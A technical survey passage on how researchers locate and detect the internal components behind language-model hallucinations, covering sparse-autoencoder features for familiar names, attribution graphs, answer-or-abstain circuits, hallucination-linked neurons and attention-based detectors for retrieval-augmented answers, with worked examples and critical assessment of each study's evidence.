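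On short factual questions, greedy decoding's choice of first token accounts for roughly 3% to 10% of errors. This range excludes errors where the right first token had a probability below 20%, although another draw might have corrected some of them. Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* reports a similar figure using a different method. Choosing among 1,000 samples with its probe corrected about 3% of the greedy errors. Sampling at a high temperature can also add errors on questions that greedy decoding gets right. No comparable figure exists for long answers, because changing one early claim alters which claims the model makes later.

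## Finding the components that make a model answer wrongly

In most short factual errors, the wrong answer already has the highest logit before decoding starts. Some part of the model either raised that logit or failed to raise the logit of the right answer or of an abstention. Because each logit is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP sublayers, researchers can look for the components responsible, alter them and see whether the answer changes.

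The sum might show that one MLP sublayer raised the logit of "03" in the birthday question, but not what the sublayer was responding to. Looking at single neurons often doesn't help, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often start by splitting hidden states into features they can interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It learns the list from the hidden states themselves. For a hidden state $x$, it calculates an activation $a_j$ for each direction $d_j$, sets the weak activations to zero and adds up the rest:

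$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of non-zero activations})$$

The first term penalises inaccurate approximations, and the second penalises using many directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 3). The network could rebuild it exactly as 3 × (1, 0) plus 3 × (0, 1), or as 3 × (1, 1) alone. The second way uses one fewer direction, so its penalty is smaller by λ. If familiar names often produce hidden states along (1, 1), the network will tend to learn that direction.

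Researchers then read the passages in which a direction is most active and give it a label such as "familiar name". The label is their interpretation, so they need to intervene on the direction to check that it affects the model's output as the label suggests.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and as unknown if all its answers were wrong, and they dropped the rest.

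Each feature's score was the share of known names it was active on minus the share of unknown names it was active on. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. The selected features were those with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, which excluded features specific to one type, such as basketball players.

The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features. The misspelled "Michael Joordan" suggests that these features respond to whether a name looks familiar, which usually, but not always, matches whether the model has facts about it.

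The autoencoders were trained on the base models, but the main intervention used the chat version of the smaller Gemma, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues gave it 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction to its hidden states, the model declined almost all of them. Adding the "known" direction instead reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model had declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer after this change. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

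The added direction was about twice as long as the hidden state, so this test shows what the direction can do, but not what it does at its normal strength. In a second, more convincing test, editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction made the model decline far fewer questions. The chat model therefore seems to use this direction when it abstains. The direction already existed in the base model, so fine-tuning probably connected it to a new behaviour.

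The same features also affect recall. In these models, some attention heads in later layers copy facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. A model that misclassifies a familiar name as unfamiliar could therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has stored.

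Recognising a name is different from expecting to answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues also searched an earlier Gemma chat model for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and on reports of undisclosed facts, so it seems to represent missing information in general.

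### Attribution graphs

These experiments changed one feature at a time. An *attribution graph* instead maps the effects that many features have on one another between the prompt and a chosen output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

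To make a graph, the researchers first train a *replacement model*, which uses interpretable features in place of the MLP neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. It reproduces the original model's activity imperfectly, so for each prompt they add correction terms, called error nodes, for the difference. They also keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how much each feature directly raises or lowers each later feature and the output token. Finally, they remove weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

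In a simple example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the logit of "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this path in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

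The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. The graphs also can't show why an attention head attended to one token rather than another, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. They would miss, for example, the effect that Ferrando and colleagues found the "unknown" feature has on attention. Outsiders can now make these graphs for popular open-weight models with software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

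### Michael Batkin, Michael Jordan and Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues first studied a name that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't recognise. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, it added "Pickleball". When they asked the same question as a user, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

The graph for the apology shows two competing paths. Features related to sport raised the logits of tokens naming sports, while "can't answer" features raised the logit of the token that began the apology, and this second path was stronger. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. Abstention therefore seems to be the default, and something has to suppress it before the model will answer. "Unknown name" features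 also increased the activation of the "can't answer" features.

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group.

The researchers then changed the features in the original model, and the results fit the graphs. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

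However, activating the "unknown name" features failed to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions that did work had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

The account suggests that a hallucination could arise when a familiar name suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model said that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

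Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Activating them for Batson made it invent a paper. This is good evidence that the features influenced both answers, but we can't tell from two questions to one model how many false citations have the same cause.

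Kalai's birthday may be a similar case. Kalai has published many papers, so DeepSeek-V3 might have recognised the name without having the date. Researchers could test this by looking for features in DeepSeek-V3 that respond to familiar names and suppressing them. If the explanation is right, the model should abstain more often.

These features help explain why a model answers at all, but not why it gives one wrong answer instead of another. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied where the content of a wrong answer might come from by making the input to several models gradually less informative. As uncertainty grew, the models activated more features that had a coherent meaning but depended little on the input. Even pure noise reliably activated recognisable concepts. The researchers could also predict hallucinations from the pattern of active features.

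### The margin between answering and abstaining

To study the model's decision to answer, Nguyen and colleagues measured how every attention head and MLP sublayer affected the *commit-abstain margin*, $\Delta$, which is the top answering token's logit minus the top abstaining token's. They did this without first choosing features to interpret.

Their ten chat models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. A question is unanswerable in KUQ if it has no definitive answer, in SQuAD 2.0 if the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer, and in MuSiQue if a document needed for a chain of reasoning is missing.

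The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). So the logits usually contained some warning, but on average the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma.

These labels describe the question, not what the model knows. A model could recognise, without checking its own memory, that nobody can answer a question about the distant future. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as giving the wrong birthday for someone.

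To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that they all add to the residual stream:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k, \qquad v_k = (u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{abstain}}) \cdot c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is what component $k$ added at the last position of the prompt. The two $u$ terms are the vectors that turn the final hidden state into the logits of the two tokens, and $\kappa$ covers the starting embedding and any constants. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5, early components contribute 6 and late ones contribute −4. The margin is then 2.5, so the model answers even though the late components pushed it towards abstaining.

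### Finding the circuit with gates

A component may contribute just as much to the margin for both kinds of question, so a large contribution doesn't make it useful for telling them apart. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each component a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted the gates in three steps, keeping the model's own parameters fixed.

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
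2. Starting from those gates, they trained again with a pressure that pushed every gate towards 1. If a gate still stayed below 0.5, they called its component abstention-promoting.
3. They returned to the gates from the first step and trained with a pressure towards 0. If a gate still stayed above 0.5, they called its component commitment-promoting.

Components whose gates simply followed the pressure mattered little. The remaining components form what the paper calls the *Commit-Abstain Circuit*. This circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%, and about a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers.

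In the first 60% to 70% of the layers, every model had more than twice as many commitment-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones, but the numbers were nearly equal by the end. Similarly, the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers even when the model went on to abstain, and only then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the margin rose for longer and its later fall was too small to make the model abstain.

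The names of the two groups can be misleading. Training favors components that separate the two kinds of question, whether they raise or lower the margin. Suppose a component contributes −2 to the margin on unanswerable questions and nothing on answerable ones. It helps the model abstain correctly, so training would keep its gate open and the rules would label it commitment-promoting.

This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made the model answer more often, the opposite of what their name suggests. Removing them changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also reduced the margin's AUROC by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this group maintains the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions.

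### Amplifying each side of the circuit

Multiplying a group's output by up to 3 gives a clearer picture of which way it pushes. The table shows the average error rates.

| Change to the model | Answerable questions it declined | Unanswerable questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplified commitment-promoting components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplified abstention-promoting components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

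The groups' names are therefore accurate on average. Each group reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so moderate amplification mostly changes how willing the model is to answer.

At much higher strengths, the two groups behaved differently. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even with the abstention-promoting components multiplied by as much as 1,000. The model rescales its hidden state before each layer, so amplifying a component this much shrinks everything else, and later layers respond almost entirely to that component's direction. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention-promoting components can correct the model's tendency to answer but are too weak to guarantee abstention by themselves.

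The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. The study counts every token outside a short list of abstention openings as the start of an answer. Extreme amplification may leave the model unable to process the question, and whatever token it then favours will probably count as an answer. At moderate strengths, where the results don't depend on such an unusual hidden state, the two groups had effects of similar size.

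### A detector built from the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide when each model should abstain. Its inputs were each circuit component's contribution to the margin and summaries of these contributions, such as their mean. It estimated the probability that the question was answerable, and the model abstained if this fell below a threshold. The table compares this method with three others on test questions, with results averaged across the ten models.

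| Method | AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer if the margin is at least zero | 0.782 | 69.2% |
| Same kind of network, random components outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69.4% |
| HaMI, a detector trained on full hidden states | 0.838 | 79.2% |
| Network trained on the circuit | 0.864 | 81.4% |

The circuit's network made 12.2 percentage points more correct decisions than the margin alone. It also reduced the share of answerable questions that the models declined to answer, from 32.0% to 12.7%. The poor result for random components shows that the choice of components mattered. But HaMI, which doesn't use the circuit, achieved most of this improvement. Much of the 12.2 points therefore comes from training a detector on labelled questions, and a smaller part from finding the circuit first.

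Adding up the contributions to get the margin discards information. A total of 2 could come from two weak contributions, or from a strong contribution towards answering and a nearly equal one towards abstaining. The network can distinguish these cases, but a simpler classifier that only took a weighted sum of the same inputs still gained 10.6 points, so most of the benefit came from weighting the components differently.

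The gain was smaller on HotpotQA and SelfAware, two datasets that the network hadn't trained on. There, the network's decisions were correct an average of 6.9 percentage points more often than the margin's. This average includes two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which the researchers found new circuits and trained new networks.

### Whether the warning reaches the output

*The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, first version, March 2026) makes a stronger claim than Nguyen and colleagues do. It argues that models reliably detect uncertain questions but that this information is largely disconnected from the output.

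One paper compared 500 factual questions with 2,000 impossible ones, such as questions with false premises, and a set of difficult questions that models usually get wrong. At each layer, it averaged the hidden states for the factual questions and for the uncertain ones. In a Qwen 2.5 model, the distance between the averages grew from about 0.3 at the first layer to 156 near the last. Hidden states for uncertain questions also spread out in more directions. The paper describes them as having two to three times as many effective dimensions, but its figures for three language models give ratios of only 1.3 to 1.6. The ratio for an image generator was 2.5.

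Their main intervention used small base models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained a probe on a middle layer to separate factual from uncertain questions, then added its estimate, multiplied by a constant, to the logit of a token such as "unsure". Refusals on uncertain questions rose from 0% to 100% for Llama and 99.75% for Qwen.

This shows that the hidden states contain enough information to separate the question sets. It is weaker evidence of a broken connection inside the model, because a large enough addition to any token's logit will make the model choose that token. The result also covers only uncertain questions, so it doesn't show how many factual questions the model would refuse under the same method. A base model has had little training to abstain, so a refusal rate of zero is unsurprising. The chat models that Nguyen and colleagues tested favoured abstaining on about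 73% of unanswerable questions, which means much of the warning did reach their outputs.

Ruscio and Thompson also pushed hidden states along the line between the two averages to test whether that direction affects the output. In Llama's middle layers, this changed the most likely next token in 79% of cases, but a random direction of the same length changed it in 74%. For Qwen, the figures were 27% and 26%. The difference was larger in Llama's late layers, at 66% and 43%. Many large changes alter the output in any direction, so interventions like these need random controls.

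### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao and colleagues looked for single neurons linked to hallucination, using the 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and the 1,000 it always answered wrongly. First, GPT-4o marked the tokens in each response that contained the factual answer. The researchers then measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its MLP sublayer:

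$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is what the neuron added and $h$ is the sublayer's whole output. A neuron that added a vector of norm 2 to an output of norm 50 would score 0.04. For each response, they averaged these scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.

Next, they trained a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses. They included the answer tokens of correct responses as negative examples, to avoid selecting neurons just because they are active when the model states a fact. They also included the non-answer tokens of every response, to rule out neurons that are active throughout a sentence.

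The classifier's training penalised the sum of the absolute values of its weights, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$. This *L1 penalty* pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which Gao and colleagues call *H-Neurons*, made up less than 0.1% of the total in each of the six models. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them among its 348,160 neurons.

The researchers chose the strength of the penalty based on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons switched off. The small number of selected neurons therefore shows that a few are enough for useful predictions, but not that the others contain no information about errors.

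The classifiers also worked on other kinds of question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they correctly classified 66% to 76% of answers, compared with 53% to 67% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the classifiers for five of the six models scored between 72% and 97%. The one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, below the 51% reached with random neurons. For Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 81%, which suggests that questions about invented things were easy to recognise in that model.

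To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or carried out harmful instructions. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor increased. Each increase of 1 in the factor raised their rates by an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, although some rates fell over parts of the range. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety.

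That could help explain why a model invents an answer when a user demands one. But these tests measure compliance, and most don't involve recalling facts. The researchers found the neurons using wrong TriviaQA answers, and the tests don't show whether the neurons caused those answers.

Gao and colleagues also argue that the neurons originate in pre-training. Classifiers trained on the chat models predicted errors better than chance in all six corresponding base models. For the Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA exceeded 0.86. The neurons' weights also changed less during fine-tuning than those of most other neurons.

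This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the signal, but it doesn't show that pre-training produced neurons whose function is to produce hallucinations. The neurons might respond to something that often accompanies errors, such as an obscure subject, which would be useful for a base model to represent. The result fits the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that features from a base model control abstention in the chat model.

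### Why other neurons could do the same job

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked. In Gemma, four to nine neurons were enough for an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions. The particular neurons were much less reliable than the predictions.

Of the 22 neurons the method selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. An L1 penalty makes the choice between such correlated neurons somewhat arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is the same whether the first neuron gets all the weight, the second gets it all, or they split it equally. If the neurons differ slightly, a few training examples can determine which one the method keeps.

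An *L2 penalty*, which sums the squared weights, favours splitting weight equally between two neurons (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5) over putting it all on one (1² = 1). Cavus and colleagues ranked the neurons by their weights under this penalty and took as many from the top as the L1 penalty had chosen. At most a quarter of the neurons were in both sets, and for Natural Questions none were.

They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of ten neurons that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for Natural Questions. Selections this small would have almost zero overlap by chance, so the method's results are partly repeatable. But a different sample would have produced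 a noticeably different list of "hallucination neurons".

The neurons selected for Natural Questions and BioASQ did not overlap, yet the classifier trained on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.81 when tested on BioASQ. This is the clearest evidence that the signal is available from more than one set of neurons. However, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, and one neuron in layer 16 appeared in the selections for both models.

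Correlation between neurons also makes it harder to test whether any one of them causes errors. If several neurons perform the same function, switching off one may have little effect because the others still perform it.

When Cavus and colleagues switched off Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop of 2.4 percentage points was statistically significant, but switching off random neurons in the same layers also reduced accuracy, to 48.2%, so only about 1 point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activity also reduced accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

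Switching off the neurons lowered accuracy, which would be unexpected if their main effect were to cause false answers. One possible explanation is that the neurons make the model over-compliant. With them off, the model might abstain more often, and the researchers' grading rules counted refusals as incorrect. Measured accuracy would then fall even if the model made fewer false statements. Counting false answers and abstentions separately would show whether this happened.

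## Explaining and detecting departures from a supplied document

Gao and colleagues found their neurons using questions that models had to answer from memory. A model can also answer incorrectly when the right answer is in its prompt. This is a common problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system finds documents and the model answers from them.

Suppose a hospital lowers its paracetamol limit from 4 grams a day to 3, and a patient gives a model the new leaflet and asks for the limit. Training text usually gives 4 grams for adults, so the model has probably learned that figure. Suppose also that attention heads copy "3" from the leaflet and raise its logit by 4, while MLP sublayers recall the usual limit and raise the logit of "4" by 3. If the two logits are otherwise equal, the model gives "3" a probability of 73% and "4" a probability of 27%. These probabilities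 would swap if the heads added only 2, or if the MLP sublayers added 5. The same wrong answer can therefore come from weak copying or strong recall.

The model might also add that patients should avoid alcohol, which is sensible advice but isn't in the leaflet. Nothing in the leaflet conflicts with this advice, and the model fills the gap with knowledge from its training.

A researcher can check whether memory is a plausible source of the error by asking the question without the leaflet, then asking again with the leaflet's limit changed to 2 or 5 grams. If the answer is 4 grams every time, the leaflet's figure is not affecting it.

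When the conflict is this direct, models usually follow the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so at least 94% of the time when the prompt didn't draw attention to what they had learned. It also describes an earlier experiment in which adding an irrelevant passage made models abandon a remembered answer in over 60% of cases. Contextual hallucinations are the opposite problem, in which the document doesn't suppress the model's memory enough.

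### Attention to the document

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends less to the document and more to its own output. For each attention head, at each step, they calculated

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{document}}}{A_{\text{document}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

where $A_{\text{document}}$ is the average attention weight on a token of the supplied text and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average on a token the model has already generated. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a 1,000-token document and 20% to 20 generated tokens. The averages are 0.0008 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.07. With the same split after 100 generated tokens, the ratio is 0.29. It can therefore rise as an answer gets longer, even if the head divides its attention in the same way.

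Chuang and colleagues averaged the ratio for each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 attention heads over a stretch of text and trained linear classifiers on the averages. The model wrote 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions with supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. A classifier trained on the answers had an AUROC of 0.85 on the summaries, and one trained on the summaries had 0.82 on the answers. The best probes on hidden states did about as well, at 0.84 and 0.85.

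Those tests used passages that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported text, but a detector running during generation doesn't have those boundaries. With windows of eight tokens, the AUROC of the attention ratios fell to 0.66 in both directions, and the hidden-state probes scored below 0.60. The hidden-state probes did better on the kind of task they were trained on, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the attention ratios. The attention ratios seem to hold less information about a particular task but transfer better to another.

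For some heads, a low ratio, meaning relatively little attention to the document, predicted a supported answer. For others, a high ratio did, and the classifier needed both kinds of head to do well. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the answer consistent with the document and others keep it consistent with itself.

They also used the classifier to guide Llama's writing. At each step, Llama sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the program kept the one with the best score. On another set of 1,000 news articles, this reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414. A separate model that checks texts for contradictions, trained on far more examples, reduced it to 410. The classifier's score therefore helps to choose between continuations, but the experiment didn't change the model's attention, so it can't show that low attention to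 the document causes hallucinations.

A classifier trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama also worked on the 13-billion-parameter version after the researchers fitted a mapping between the two models' attention heads. Its AUROC on the larger model was 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for classifiers trained on that model. *LEMON* (2026) proposes a monitor for attention patterns that doesn't need training on each new model.

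### Copying heads and remembered knowledge

A model can attend to the right passage and still not use it. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined hallucinated responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat and asked GPT-4o whether the passage that received the most attention was relevant to the error. GPT-4o judged it relevant in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right place and lost the information later in the computation.

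The responses came from RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses in which people marked every unsupported passage. Six models wrote them while answering questions, summarising news and describing structured data. The researchers calculated two scores for each token of a response, one for how well the model used the document and one for how much it drew on memory.

1. The *external context score* takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most and averages their final hidden states. It then measures how similar this average is to the final hidden state of the current token.
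2. The *parametric knowledge score* compares the next-token probabilities that the model would give just before and just after an MLP sublayer. The more the sublayer changes them, the higher the score.

In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average for supported responses than for hallucinated ones. The heads that best separated the two kinds of response tended to be *copying heads*, whose weights make them raise the logits of the tokens they attend to. The later MLP sublayers had higher parametric knowledge scores in hallucinated responses.

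The second score measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the paracetamol example, an MLP sublayer that raises the probability of "4" from 30% to 70% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 70% to 30%. A high score could therefore come from recall that supports the document.

The resulting detector adds up the parametric knowledge scores of selected MLP sublayers and subtracts the external context scores of selected copying heads, with a fitted weight for each group. On RAGTruth, the better version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B.

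This evidence is all correlational, so Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late MLP sublayers by ten. Each change lowered the probability of supported responses more than the same change to nearby components did, so the chosen components matter for producing supported text. But they measured the probability of existing responses, so the test doesn't show that these components cause the hallucinations the model normally writes.

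A second intervention, which bears more directly on that question, strengthened the copying heads and weakened the MLP sublayers when the detector flagged a token. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses somewhat more truthful than the unmodified model's.

A fixed list of components may not work for every document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads that pushed the model towards the document and heads that pushed it towards memory could switch roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two sources. Changing one head may therefore not reliably push a model towards either source, and the effect of changing several heads together isn't always the sum of their separate effects.

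### Tokens that absorb attention

Many attention heads give much of their attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens *attention sinks*. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026; presented at ICML) uses them to build a detector called SinkProbe.

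A token's *sink score* for a given attention head is the average attention it receives from the tokens after it. If four later tokens give it 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of their attention, its score is 75%. SinkProbe keeps the few highest scores from every head, without recording which tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a linear classifier.

The largest sink was nearly always in the prompt, but smaller ones were often in the model's answer. The location of a sink connects SinkProbe to Lookback Lens, because a sink in the answer draws attention away from the document and lowers the lookback ratio. A sink in the prompt can raise the ratio even if most of the document gets little attention.

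Across four models and seven datasets, SinkProbe had the highest AUROC among attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Most of the datasets test trivia or mathematics, so this result is weak evidence of how well SinkProbe detects departures from a document. SQuAD 2.0 is more relevant because it tests reading comprehension. On that dataset, SinkProbe's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.80, and Lookback Lens's ranged from 0.022 lower to 0.003 higher.

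A sink affects the head's output only if the head takes a lot of information from that token. Binkowski and colleagues found that the classifier relied most on layers where attention outputs were larger for hallucinated answers, especially in the middle of the model. They did not alter any sinks, and they say their evidence doesn't establish a cause.

### False citations

A statement can be true and supported by one of the documents but still cite the wrong one. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one document lists a dose of 100 mg and another lists 10 mg. The model correctly writes 100 mg but cites the document that lists 10 mg.

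*FACTUM* calculates four scores when the model writes the number of the cited document:

- how similar that token's hidden state is to those of the document tokens it attends to;
- how much attention goes to the first token of the text, which usually acts as a sink;
- how large a change the MLP sublayers make to the residual stream;
- whether the attention heads and MLP sublayers push the residual stream in similar directions.

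The researchers had two Llama 3 models write reports from up to 15 documents each, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the claim. The detector's best AUROC was 0.72 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A detector using ReDeEP's scores and the same type of classifier scored 0.67 and 0.54. The data contained only 107 false citations from the 8-billion-parameter model, and about two thirds of the citations the detector flagged were actually correct.

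Correct citations were associated with more attention to the first token and larger changes by the MLP sublayers. This conflicts with *ReDeEP*, which treats strong recall from memory as a warning sign, so neither study's score can be treated as a general measure of hallucination. Dassen and colleagues suggest that remembered knowledge can confirm a document's content. The two studies also used different measures and tasks. A large change to the residual stream needn't change the next-token probabilities much, and choosing a source number is a different task from stating a fact.

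Dassen and colleagues also argue that the pattern depends on model size. In the smaller model, the heads and MLP sublayers agreed more when a citation was correct. In the larger model, correct citations came with less agreement in the features chosen for the most accurate classifier, but more in those chosen for the other two types of classifier. This mixed result is weak evidence that the larger model uses a different strategy. The study contains no interventions, so its account of how citations go wrong remains a hypothesis.

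### Detecting the error with another model

The detectors above take their signals from the model that wrote the response. An *observer probe* instead gives the document and the finished response to a second model, the observer, and classifies the observer's hidden states without having it generate any text. The method works even if a closed model wrote the response, because it requires only the text.

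O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, trained a linear probe on an observer model's hidden state at the final full stop. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations flagged, and reach 1 only if both are perfect. The probe scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, it scored 0.75 on ContraTales, a set of short stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut. A detector based on lookback ratios scored 0.48 on the same stories.

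The news scores are probably too high. The researchers had a GPT-4.1 model insert an invented detail into each summary, and such details may be easier to recognise than errors a model makes on its own.

They also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They added the direction to Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at layer 10 as the model began each of 128 summaries. With a strong push towards hallucination, GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained a hallucination. With an equally strong push the other way, the rate was 35%, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive.

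This intervention shows that the direction can influence hallucination, but not that it represents hallucination specifically. A similar probe run on ordinary text gave its lowest scores to passages full of repeated phrases. The direction may partly separate new material from repeated material, and a summary that repeats itself has fewer opportunities to add a false detail.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) compared seven observers with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, all seven had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, so a small observer was nearly as good as a large one. But the 18 signals included an existing text-based detector's score, so the result doesn't come from hidden states and attention alone. On documents from a collection not used in training, all seven were less accurate than another text-based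 checker.

### Transfer between writers

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report the largest test of a simple observer probe. The probe averages the hidden states of the response tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear classifier. They trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others. The AUROC rose from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. By contrast, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on a 500-response sample of RAGTruth, and all scored close to chance.

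The table shows how the larger observer did on responses from each writer.

| Writer | Responses with unsupported content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |

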